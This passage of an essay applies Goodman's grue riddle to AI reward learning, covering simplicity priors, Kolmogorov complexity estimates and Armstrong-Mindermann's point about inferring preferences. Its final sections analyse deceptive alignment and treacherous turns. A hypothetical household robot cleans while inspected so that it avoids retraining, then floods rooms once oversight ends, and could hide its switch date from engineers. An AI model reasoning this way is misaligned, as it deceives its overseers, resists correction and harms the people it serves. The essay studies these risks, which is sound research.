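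Neth offers a reason to prefer the colour version. If we draw the stones at random, and their colours don't depend on when we examine them, any sequence of colours should be as likely as the same colours in another order. This reason holds in any language, but it rests on an assumption about emeralds and how we sample them, and the same assumption would be a bad one for some rewards. A learner with this kind of prior, called exchangeable, cannot learn that green and blue alternate, however long they have done so, and keeps the chance of green near one half. It would also never learn the robot's yearly change from clearing snow to watering the garden.

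### No model, no inference

Sober concludes that we should stop looking for an answer in logic or in past observations. We expect emeralds to be alike in colour because we think that they share a microstructure and that microstructure determines colour. This is a substantive claim about the world, including its future. He argues that without some claim of this kind, past observations cannot make a prediction even probable. He regards asking for an answer that makes no such claim as ill-formed, like asking which types of butter can cut a diamond.

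He supports this with a case in which the evidence confirms a generalisation but gives no information about the next instance. In a slightly simplified version, we put two balls in an urn, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour of each, green for heads and red for tails. We then take them out one at a time. The chance that both are green is initially 1/4. If the first is green, that chance rises to 1/2, but the chance that the second is green was 1/2 all along. This result depends on what we know about how the urn was filled. If we instead knew that all the balls came from a single-colour factory batch, we could infer the colour of the second ball from the first.

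Sober grants that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than its rival. But he thinks this counts as evidence only if some fact about the world makes the simpler claim more probable, and that once we have stated that fact, we no longer need to appeal to simplicity.

For reward learning, the claim could be that the people who judge the robot in 2030 will want what they wanted in 2029. This is usually a safe assumption, and it supports R as a description of what people want. But to determine which objective the robot has acquired, we need a claim about training. The obvious counterpart to an emerald's microstructure is the network's weights, which stay the same through the switch if nobody retrains the network. But fixed weights can compute either R or G, since G is a fixed rule that takes the date as an input.

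### Learnability and sparsity

Aaronson approached the riddle through computer science in 2011. The theory of learnability, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, replaces "simple" with the number of hypotheses a learner is willing to consider. Suppose that the correct one is among them, and that the learner finds one that fits m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will be wrong on at most a share ε of future cases of the same kind if

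m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses.

With a million hypotheses and ε and δ both set to 1%, the learner needs 1,843 examples. Adding a switching partner for every hypothesis doubles N and raises the requirement to 1,912. The formula doesn't depend on vocabulary, because renaming hypotheses doesn't change how many there are. But this guarantee, like the other classic ones, covers only the training distribution, so the 69 extra examples don't protect against G.

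Aaronson thought that green suits the world and grue doesn't, and that no analysis of language will explain this fact about the world. He did not claim that complexity theory solves the riddle, only that vocabulary matters less as problems grow. Someone with no word for green can define it once, in terms of grue and bleen, and then use it freely. The definition adds a fixed amount to the length of every description, which hardly matters for a long one. This helps little in choosing between R and G, because they also differ by a fixed amount, a date and a second rule.

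In his 2023 talk, Aaronson proposed sparsity, a preference for hypotheses that depend on few inputs, as the key to the solution. The intended function from the earlier example, f(t, e) = e, uses only e, which marks a stone as an emerald, while the grue function also uses the time t.

By itself this doesn't remove the symmetry. We can replace e with a new input g, which equals e before T and 1 − e from T onwards. The pair (t, g) carries the same information as (t, e), but the grue function is now just g, which uses one input, while the intended function is "g before T, 1 − g from T onwards", which uses two.

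Aaronson and colleagues address this dependence on language by making the inputs part of the theory. They start from the claim that the world reaches us through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and then apply Occam's razor to the number of features a hypothesis uses. Sparsity therefore relies on something outside itself to fix the language, which for a machine is its hardware. A camera outputs brightness at each pixel, not g, so a designer who wanted g as an input would have to connect a camera to a clock.

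Aaronson suggested that a network's architecture and weight decay both encourage sparsity. Weight decay is a routine part of training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Suppose that one of the robot's inputs is 0 until 2030 and 1 afterwards. Because it is 0 throughout training, no example increases the weights attached to it, and weight decay shrinks them. When the input changes to 1, it has little effect. This is about the best case for sparsity. If the date arrives as an ordinary number or as text that is also useful for other things, such as knowing which day the bins go out, the connections stay, and a switch in 2030 can use them. In a later talk, Aaronson asked more tentatively whether the real successes of generalisation beyond the training distribution could be explained by sparsity or by a maximum margin principle, which favours the boundary between categories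 that stays furthest from the training examples.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong objective. A learner that prefers rewards with fewer inputs will favour one that ignores the date, even when the law on bleach is about to change. A duck classifier that relies only on water in the background may use fewer features than one that has learned the shapes of ducks.

### What an instrument can measure directly

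Scorzato also ties the language to instruments, but he starts from measurement error. He shows that for any theory, we can invent a symbol Ξ that measures how far the world departs from it, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. This makes every theory equally short. In his view, the standard measure of description length doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the programming language.

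His solution is to ask whether anyone can measure Ξ directly. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a margin around it, such as 20 ± 1 °C, never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". He calls the region of possible values convex, meaning that it contains every value between any two of its points. Suppose someone examines a green stone within about a second of T, using a clock accurate to about a second. The colour is certain, but the stone is grue if the examination came just before T and bleen if it came just after. The result in terms of grue is two separate regions, which shows that the person measured colour and time and then combined them.

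A critic will ask why nobody could build a grue detector. Scorzato answers that a detector with wider margins of error is easy to build, but it is less accurate than a colorimeter and a clock. A detector that matched their accuracy would need new physical laws and new quantities, which make the theory longer. He accepts that convexity alone is not enough, because physics relies on things that nobody can measure directly, and someone can use respectable terms to state a silly theory with a long list of exceptions. So he defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that keeps both its logical content and its measurable predictions, with the same precision. Ξ = 0 generally doesn't keep the measurable predictions at that precision.

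This breaks the symmetry between green and grue for anyone who accepts his postulate about measurement. Its effect for a reward learner is less clear, because the split at T comes from uncertainty about the time, and a language model with "1 January 2030" in its prompt receives the date as exact text. Scorzato also aims to describe which theories scientists accept, and he explicitly does not claim that they are more likely to be true. Applying his account to networks would therefore require separate evidence that training favors the same theories.

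### Where a network's categories come from

If instruments fix the language, a camera and a human eye should lead to roughly similar categories. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives reasons to doubt this. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too faint for people to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against the early assumption that such networks were relying on noise in their training data. Networks that they trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary photos well. When they removed features that people cannot recognise from the images used for training, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos. So at least some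 of these features carry real information, and a network that relies on them is projecting predicates for which we have no words.

Some evidence points away from alien categories. In another study Buckner describes, people guessed which labels a network had given to seemingly meaningless images, and they did better than chance on most of them. He also warns that a feature can predict well without belonging to the thing we care about. For example, a lens flare indicates where the light is in a photograph, but the flare is not part of the scene. He suggests training several different kinds of network on the same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be a by-product of one design. If the household robot's test for a clean room depends on something like a lens flare, a new camera could act as an unforeseen switch condition.

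Unlike image classifiers, language models train on data already divided into human categories. Before reward training, a language model has learned to predict a vast amount of writing in which grass, emeralds and traffic lights are green, and "grue" hardly appears outside philosophy. Goodman's entrenchment therefore helps predict what the model will learn, even if, as Sober objected, usage is no evidence about stones. Usage is most of what the model learns from, so "clean" is very likely easier for it to pick up than "clood".

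However, a model trained on human text could still have internal features as strange as those of the image classifiers. Even if human writing does supply the model's categories, some of them already describe behavior that changes with the circumstances, such as probation, school inspections, and employees who work hard only when the manager is in the room. "Flood the rooms from 1 January 2030" is an odd rule in any human language, but "behave until the inspectors have gone" is ordinary English, so a model doesn't need an invented word to represent it.

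## What a simplicity prior does to switching hypotheses

The training data don't change the prior odds between R and G, so the obvious remedy is a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general prior of this kind in 1964. It favours R over any particular G by an amount we can estimate in bits. The advantage is smaller against switching hypotheses as a group, and smaller still if the model already has a concept for the switch condition. The size of the advantage also depends on the choice of programming language.

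### Pricing a switching hypothesis

The description length K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million ones has a small K because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million, since no program does much better than listing them. The universal prior, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, defines it, gives a hypothesis h the weight

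w(h) = 2^(−K(h)).

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Programs must be self-delimiting (no valid program is the beginning of another), which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, which Hutter counts as a strength. Laplace, who believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. But his prior spread belief evenly over all possible frequencies of sunrise, so it gave zero probability to the claim that the sun will rise every day forever, and no number of sunrises could raise that. Under the universal prior, sunrises can confirm the claim, just as green emeralds can confirm that all emeralds are green. However, the universal prior also gives a positive weight to the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, so it never excludes that hypothesis.

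A program for G can consist of a program for R, a program for R′, a test for the switch condition C, and a short instruction that chooses between the two rewards. So

K(G) ≤ K(R) + K(R′) + K(C) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction. The formula gives an upper limit because the parts may share code. If R′ is the opposite of R, for example, the program can compute R and change the sign, which takes only a few bits.

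Suppose C is a date. Thirty years contain about 10,957 days, so picking one takes log₂ 10,957, or 13.4 bits. This figure holds only if the thirty-year limit is fixed in advance. Otherwise the program must also mark where the number ends. Hutter gives the bound K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, apart from a constant. The second term is the number of bits used to state how many digits the number has, and for day 10,957 the two terms total 20.9 bits.

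Suppose R′ ("flood the rooms") takes 20 bits and c is 5. With the thirty-year limit, G then takes 38.4 more bits than R, so R's prior probability is about 370 billion times G's.

### Adding up the dates

That figure is for a switch on one particular day. The robot's owners would be equally unhappy with a flood on any other day, so they need the total for all 10,957 hypotheses. Specifying the date divides each hypothesis's weight by 10,957, so together they have the weight that one would have if its date added nothing to its description length. The odds against the group are 2^25 to 1, or about 34 million to 1.

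Removing the thirty-year limit changes little. The weights 2^(−K(T)), summed over every possible T, add up to a positive constant no greater than 1, so the penalty for the whole group comes only from R′, the instruction and a small constant. If we also sum over all possible rewards after the switch, the penalty for any particular R′ largely disappears too, and the odds against "R until some date, then something else" may be only about 2^c, or 32 to 1 in the example, apart from another constant. Most of these alternatives would be harmless or make no sense, since they include rewards for arbitrary combinations of actions. But to conclude that the danger is small, we would need to know what share of the weight belongs to harmful rewards, which K doesn't measure.

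Hutter proves a similar result for predictions. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal machine, given random bits as its program, prints a string that begins with x. After n ones in a row, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is

M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

Half of the proof amounts to building switching hypotheses. It takes each program that would print the string of ones so far and adds a routine that counts to step n, prints the other symbol and stops. The routine's length is fixed except for the part that encodes n, so each new program is longer than the original by K(n) bits plus a constant.

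### Magic numbers

For most n, 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n, so a break at the next step soon becomes very unlikely. But K(n) does not rise steadily. The number 2^20, or 1,048,576, has a short description, "two to the power of twenty", while most numbers near it have to be written out. Hutter says that M therefore gives doom a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by treating the bound on K(n) as exact. An ordinary number near 2^20 then takes 28.6 bits to describe, and the number 20 takes 8.5. If "raise two to this power" takes another 10 bits, a break at step 2^20 has a weight of about 1 in 380,000, compared with about 1 in 420 million for a break at an ordinary step nearby.

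Hutter thinks that this is not completely absurd, although it looks superstitious. He points out that people expected serious software failures on 1 January 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that the probability of a 0 stays almost negligible even at such numbers, though it is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. The peaks also can't be too large or too frequent, because the sum of M(0 | 1ⁿ) over all n is finite.

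Another reason they give not to worry is that we seldom know n exactly. Nobody knows how many ravens they have seen, and averaging over the possible numbers smooths out the peaks. This doesn't apply to a robot with an episode counter, because a reading of 1,048,576 gives its exact place in the sequence.

### A learner that stops learning

For a sequence that follows a fixed rule, M's total error is at most K ln 2, where K is the description length of the whole sequence and the error at each step is the probability M assigned to wrong answers. If K is 60 bits, the total is at most about 42, even if the sequence never ends. The limit also applies to sequences with a switch, but it is higher because they take more bits to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a long, simple sequence that suddenly becomes complex, and they explain that the larger K already accounts for the errors after the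 change.

They also discuss a bound on the errors still to come, proportional to K(μ | x) + K(n). Here μ is the true rule, x is the record so far, n is its length, and K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that takes x as input. If every image so far has been the same complicated picture, K(μ | x) is close to zero, because the program only has to copy the picture from x. If the rule is about to switch from R to R′, the record contains R but no information about R′ or the date of the switch, so the bound still includes the program length needed to specify both.

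All these guarantees are for a learner that sees the outcome of each step and updates on it. Hutter says they suit that setting, but that with a fixed number of observations "they give no guarantee on the next instance". A network whose weights stop changing at deployment has learned from a fixed number of observations. If it has learned the wrong rule about what happens after the switch, it can't recover after a limited number of mistakes, and the household robot would keep flooding rooms until somebody turned it off.

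### Now or eventually

A break at the next step is much less likely than a break at some later step. The probability of a later break is the sum of 2^(−K(k)) over every step k from n onwards, again up to a constant factor. If we treat the bound on K as exact and ignore the constants, the probability of a break at the next step is 1/(n (log₂ n)²), and the sum is about 0.69/log₂ n. After a million ones, the probability of a break is about 1 in 400 million at the next step and 3.5% at some later step. After a trillion ones, the probability of a later break is still 1.7%.

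With the true K, the sum falls even more slowly, and more slowly than any rate that a program can compute. Let r(n) be a computable rate that falls steadily to zero, and for any whole number b, let N be the first step at which r has fallen to 2^(−b). A short program can find N from the formula for r and the number b, so K(N) is at most log₂ b + 2 log₂ log₂ b plus a constant. A break at step N therefore has a probability of at least 1/(b (log₂ b)²), up to a constant factor. At any step n where r has fallen to 2^(−(b−1)) but not yet to 2^(−b), step N is still to come, so the probability of a later break is at least as large. For large b, this is far above 2^(−(b−1)), and so above r(n). Since this works for every large b, the true probability eventually stays above r.

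For example, suppose r(n) = 1/log₂ n. This rate falls to 1/1,024 at step 2^1024, which has 309 digits but a very short description. Ignoring constants, a break at exactly that step has a probability of about 0.9%, so the proposed rate is too low by a factor of nine.

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, observes that, strictly speaking, M(0 | 1ⁿ) tends to zero "extremely slowly", because there are always astronomically large n with an exceptionally small K(n). He adds that an observer would typically not notice these exceptions, since M(0 | 1ⁿ) is close to 1/n for most n. No robot will run for 2^1024 steps, so much of the probability of a later break has no practical importance. For a robot with a limited service life, the more useful figure is the probability of a break before its running time doubles. On the same approximation, that probability is about 1 in 600 for a robot that has run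 for a million steps.

### What the model already knows

So far, the robot has had to build its switch condition from scratch. A test for deployment would need a very long program, because it would have to define customers, contracts and homes in terms of camera pixels. But a language model has been trained on text about all of these before reward training begins.

Hutter handles background knowledge by giving the universal machine a record y of everything already known, so a hypothesis h has weight 2^(−K(h | y)). He argues that extra knowledge never misleads the learner. For the true hypothesis μ, K(μ | y) is at most K(μ), up to a constant, so the bound on total error can only improve. But y can also shorten the descriptions of false hypotheses. The odds between R and G depend on K(G | y) − K(R | y), which can shrink if y contains a ready-made switch condition.

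In the following table, we assume the model has 1,000 concepts that it can refer to by number, one of which is "deployed". The real number is unknown and may be much larger.

| Switch condition | Bits | Prior weight divided by |
|---|---|---|
| A particular day in the next 30 years | 13.4 | 11,000 |
| The same day, with no time limit fixed in advance | 20.9 | 2 million |
| 1 January in a particular one of the next 30 years | 4.9 | 30 |
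| A particular concept the model already has, such as "deployed" | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| Two such concepts together, such as "yellow" and "doormat" | 19.9 | 1 million |

A round date takes few bits to describe if the model knows the calendar, and a deployment test takes fewer bits than an arbitrary day. If R′ is simply the opposite of R, and changing the sign and choosing between the rewards take 5 bits together, then "clean until deployed, then do the opposite" takes only 15 bits more than R. The odds against it are about 33,000 to 1, compared with 370 billion to 1 for flooding from one particular day. Real models may not have these odds, since whether networks favour short descriptions is a matter for experiment. But we can't tell how many bits a switch takes from its wording alone, because that depends on which concepts the model has.

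### Choosing the machine

Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on the choice of universal machine, which is effectively a choice of programming language. The standard defence is the invariance theorem, which says that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on what is being described. For grue, that constant is about as large as the advantage in description length we hoped the non-switching hypothesis would have.

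Let U be an ordinary universal machine that prints the colour of one emerald a day, with 1 for green and 0 for blue. Let V run the same programs as U but swap 1 and 0 from day T onwards. V is also universal, by a theorem of Müller's that covers all such reversible recodings. The shortest program that prints "green every day" on U prints the grue sequence on V, and vice versa, so switching from U to V exactly swaps the description lengths of green and grue. Each machine can simulate the other with a translation program that contains T, so no description length changes by more than about K(T). If T is a day in the next thirty years, the prior based on U favours green by at most about 11,000 to 1, and the prior based on V favours grue by the same factor.

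Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the sequence, which makes it so long that the choice between reasonable machines matters less. But this can't help with a switch that is still in the future. Until T, every program prints the same thing on U and V, so a record that ends before T has the same description length on both machines, even if it includes all of science. If V is unreasonable, it must be because of something other than the record, such as the hardware.

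Müller gives up on finding a correct universal machine. In his theory, description lengths determine what an observer will see next, and the theory makes only predictions that hold for every universal machine. He proves that a regularity which a program can check, and which has held so far, tends to continue. He then raises Goodman's problem. Suppose test f checks whether the latest bit is 1, and test f′ does the same until step N but afterwards checks whether the latest bit is 0. N is a large number with no short description. If every bit so far has been 1 and step N has not come, both regularities have held, so the theorem applies to both.

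He answers that the theorem describes only the long run. Since f is simpler, its regularity becomes established much sooner, and f′ catches up only long after step N, and only if the observer has seen the bits change. This is a reasonable account of an observer who keeps watching, but it relies on N being complex, so it applies less well to a switch at step 2^20 or on 1 January 2030. The theorem about persistence holds for every machine, but the claim that f is simpler than f′ fails on a machine like V, whose swap at step N makes f′ the simpler test.

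### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the two usual defences of the universal prior conflict. He starts by comparing a two-line Python program that prints zeros for ever with a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. But which program is shorter depends on which operations the language treats as basic, and the second would be shorter on what he calls a "gruesome" machine.

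One defence is that the choice of prior eventually stops mattering. Any two of these priors assign zero probability to the same events, so by a standard theorem their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but notes that it does not tell us what to predict after any finite number of green emeralds. For R and G, convergence comes too late anyway, because the observations that would distinguish them arrive only after the switch.

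The other defence answers the objection that K can't be computed, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. A program can still approximate K by searching for a limited time and using the shortest description it finds, and a longer search gives a better approximation.

According to Neth, anyone who relies on approximations loses the guarantee of convergence. His argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior p that a program can compute, the construction gives a sequence that starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below one half at that step, and 0 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence because it can compute p. Yet p never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Another approximation may give the same sequence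 a positive probability. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and a later result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that the two approximations may move towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

So a defender of the universal prior must choose between a prior that guarantees convergence but that nobody can use, and a usable one for which the choice between an ordinary and a gruesome machine may matter forever. Neth considers the reply that the agent really holds the ideal prior and uses the approximations only to report it, but he doubts that any physical agent could hold a prior that no program can compute. A neural network runs as a program, so if it has anything like a simplicity prior, that prior is one of the approximations.

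The dilemma is a serious objection to the universal prior as a foundation for all inductive reasoning. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that R is easier than G for a particular network to learn. Supporting that claim requires only evidence about what is short in one language, the one that the network and its training actually supply.

### Rewards inferred from people

A simplicity prior has a further problem when the data are a person's behaviour. People make mistakes, so a learner has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so a hypothesis about the person is a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

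They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so that no further observation of the person could help. Any reward is still possible, because some planner turns it into π. Suppose the person cleans their flat every day. Each of the following pairs fits perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
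- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

No pair can be much simpler than π itself, since running the planner on the reward produces π. These three pairs need only π and a few short instructions, so they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair, which gives the person real wants and recognisable human biases, is more complex. A prior that favours short descriptions would therefore tend to favour the three useless pairs over the sensible one.

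A simplicity prior also fails to separate a planner p and reward R from the pair in which both are reversed. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Someone who wants a clean flat and plans fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants a dirty flat but plans as if they wanted the opposite. The second description is only a few bits longer, but a robot that accepted it would try to make the flat dirty.

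In one way this is worse than a switching hypothesis, because no behaviour at any date can separate (p, R) from (−p, −R). People's behaviour in 2030 could separate R from G for a learner that knew how they plan. Without that knowledge, the learner couldn't tell whether a person who started flooding rooms on 1 January 2030 had acquired a new reward or a new way of failing to pursue the old one.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the language used. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and all the others are extremely long. They call their main claims semi-formal because the claims apply to "reasonable" languages, and defining "reasonable" is an open problem. As a remedy, they propose adding "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which observation cannot supply. They note that people often agree about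 when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

Engineers who use the Bradley-Terry formula already assume that people usually pick the clip with the higher reward, which rules out the backwards planner. But the formula models mistakes as random noise, and human mistakes are often systematic.

### When a small probability matters

A hypothesis with a low prior can still matter if the loss would be large enough. A precaution that costs k and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above k/L. For example, a $20 valve that would prevent a $40,000 flood is worth fitting if the probability of a flood exceeds 1 in 2,000, which is a penalty of about 11 bits under the prior. Doubling the loss halves this threshold, which offsets one bit of the penalty.

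The losses can become large because copies of a network share an objective. If a company runs the same network in 100,000 robots and it has learned G, all the robots switch together, and floods at $40,000 each cost $4 billion. With the invented numbers above, and with flooding as the opposite of cleaning, "clean until deployed, then do the opposite" has a probability of about 1 in 33,000, so the expected loss is about $122,000. That is slightly more than the cost of a $100,000 test, so the test would be worth buying if it reliably revealed the problem before the robots were sold.

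Switching to floods on any day in the next thirty years takes 25 bits to specify, so the expected loss is only about $119, far too little to justify the test. But this figure depends on the choice of language. On a machine where the same hypotheses take ten fewer bits, the expected loss is about $122,000 again.

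## How an unchanging goal produces a treacherous turn

A simplicity prior penalises the switching hypothesis G because G contains a second reward and a switch condition. But a robot can start flooding rooms one day without storing either of these, if it has one goal that never changes and a reason to clean until that day.

An agent with an unchanging goal can behave well and then badly without any deception. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the unchanged agent still collected as many keys as it could, although most were useless.

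Suppose the household robot has the goal F, which gives 1 point for each room it floods, on any date. If it doesn't know that engineers retrain robots that flood, it floods a room on its first day of training and they correct it. If it does know, it cleans throughout training, which is what R rewards, because being retrained would stop it from flooding rooms later. It starts flooding once the engineers can no longer retrain it.

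### Treacherous turns and deceptive alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this change of behaviour the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak because cooperation serves its goals, and that cooperates more skilfully as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it strikes without warning and pursues those goals directly.

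Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the narrower idea of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). It describes a system in training, before any turn has happened, that has a goal extending beyond the current training update. The system understands that training will change this goal if it performs badly, and it expects that threat to end eventually. It therefore has a reason to perform well in training whatever its goal is. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls such systems schemers in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer may keep behaving well forever if it never gets a good opportunity to turn.

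The table compares the three goals the robot could have. In each case the network also stores general knowledge about the world and some ability to plan.

| | Intended goal (R) | Switching goal (G) | Constant other goal (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal the network stores | Clean | Clean, flood and a switch condition | Flood |
| What it works out as it runs | How to clean this room | Whether the switch condition holds, then how to clean or flood | What the engineers want and whether they could still retrain it, then whether to clean or flood |
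| When its behaviour changes | Never | When the stored condition becomes true | When flooding is worth the risk of retraining |

We can make the last entry exact. Suppose that flooding today would earn the robot g points, that it expects V points from later floods, and that flooding today leads the engineers to retrain it with probability p. Flooding today is worth g + (1 − p)V, and waiting is worth V, so the robot floods when

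p < g/V.

If the robot can flood three rooms today and expects to flood 3,000 later, it waits until the chance of retraining falls below 0.1%. If engineers inspect it every week until its support contract ends on 1 January 2030, it will start flooding rooms that day. If the company extends the contract to 2032, the robot will wait until 2032. A robot with G whose only owner never inspects it would flood rooms in 2030 in either case.

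A penalty on arbitrary dates doesn't affect F, because F contains no date and no instruction for choosing between two rewards. The robot gets the date from the world by learning when inspections end. Neither a ban on rewards that mention time nor Carnap's rule against predicates that name a particular time would exclude F. Hiding the clock from the robot helps only if the robot has no other way to tell whether anyone is still inspecting it.

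The robot's behaviour is still grue-like, even though its goal isn't. A reward model fitted to the training rewards can't compute F, because F gets the first example wrong by giving a clean room 0 points when the training record gives it 1. A policy can have F as its goal and still pass training, because the engineers score its actions, and its actions in training are the right ones.

The robot must also care enough about the future to wait. Suppose that a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a point today, and that after training the robot could flood three rooms a day indefinitely. On the first day of deployment, those floods are worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. With m days of training left, they are worth 30 × 0.9^m points, while flooding today earns 3 points, after which the engineers are certain to retrain the robot. Waiting is better only if m is 21 or less. With 22 days left, the robot floods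 at once and the engineers catch it. A robot that cares only about the current episode never has a reason to wait.

### A switching goal can also need protection

A far-sighted robot with G behaves more like one with F than the table suggests. If it maximises its total points under G, the floods of 2030 already affect its choices in 2029, like the demonstrator who saved a tank of water. If the engineers deleted the date from its goal, it would lose the points from all those floods, so it has a reason to hide the date from them. With the same discount of 0.9, the floods are worth 30 × 0.9^k points when the switch is k days away. If the robot loses 1 point by hiding the date, hiding it is worthwhile from 32 days before the switch.

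After the switch on 1 January 2030, G and F give the same points for everything. If engineers are still inspecting the robot then, the robot with G has the same reason as the robot with F to keep cleaning until they stop. The date in G therefore sets only the earliest day on which its robot might flood. If inspections end before 2030, the robot with F floods straight away, while the robot with G keeps cleaning until the switch.

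A robot's behaviour could also switch because its goal changes, if it judges the whole future by whichever rule applies today. In 2029 it would want clean rooms in 2030 as well, so it would welcome the engineers' help in deleting the date. A switch can also be a reflex. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards, presumably without any planning.

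### The argument from simplicity

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that a preference for simple solutions would tend to produce goals like F. He imagines training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. In CoinRun, for example, the designers would move the coin around until running to the right no longer worked.

A model could pass such training for several reasons, which he illustrates with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, like a model with the designers' goal built in. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it tells him, like a model that wants to find out what the designers want and do it. Blaise Pascal has other interests but follows it to avoid hell, like a model that complies because doing so serves some other goal.

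Hubinger divides each model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All the models need much the same knowledge and planning ability to do well, so only their goals differ in length. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer also has to reason about when to comply and when to defect, which might take extra parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). Hubinger answers that the model does this reasoning afresh each time it runs, using abilities it already has. On his account, scheming takes more computation, which a speed prior would penalise, but doesn't make the model's description longer.

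He then claims that almost any long-term goal will lead a model to perform well in training. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins, stamps or paperclips will perform well so that it can collect them later. Because all these goals produce the same performance, further training does little to change whichever one the model has.

Carlsmith points out that this conflicts with a strong preference for simplicity. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal isn't the simplest will lose it however well it performs, so it gains nothing by playing along. Hubinger replies that such a model could still decide to be the sort of model that plays along, because it might be the one that training favours. Carlsmith answers that a model has no reason to think this if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

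The remaining premise is that the intended goal takes a long description. Human wishes are complicated, and a full statement of a task gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while the shortest long-term goal stays the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defining "clean" as the owners mean it takes 60 bits and defining "flood" takes 20. F is then 40 bits shorter than R, so a simplicity prior favours F over R by about a trillion to 1, although the same prior favours R over G.

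Some intended goals may be short. Carlsmith gives the example of collecting gold coins within an episode. He also notes that Hubinger considers predicting the next word about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is part of why Hubinger worries less about models that have only learned to predict text.

### Pointing at a concept

A model that understands what its designers want already contains a description of it, so its goal can be a short pointer to that description. Suppose the model has 1,000 numbered concepts, as in the previous section. Pointing to either "clean" or "flood" then takes 10 bits, so F loses its 40-bit advantage.

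Hubinger anticipates this in his talk, since the model that resembles Luther uses a pointer. He thinks the difficulty is pointing at the right thing. A duckling can find its mother with the rule "follow the first thing you see", but the rule fails if humans raise the duckling. Similarly, a model could point to the reward recorded in a computer's memory, to what a particular person says or to what the head of the company says. These usually agree, but varied training will include cases where they don't, and a model that points to the wrong one will score lower in those cases. A schemer avoids this problem because it tries to do well by whatever its designers measure, so it follows their standard as soon as it learns what that is.

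Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave out honesty, because it needs the concept to know what its trainers want. A simpler goal can therefore shorten only the pointer, the part that picks out which concept the model pursues. Even with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 of the trillion parameters. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide and says the details could get tricky.

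Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. It is a tiny share of the network's capacity, but if each bit halved a goal's probability, as under the universal prior, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and without that assumption we can't calculate the odds from the number of bits. Hubinger also doesn't settle how large the gap is. He thinks that modest changes to training could make up for 10 bits, but that 10,000 would require a fundamentally different training method.

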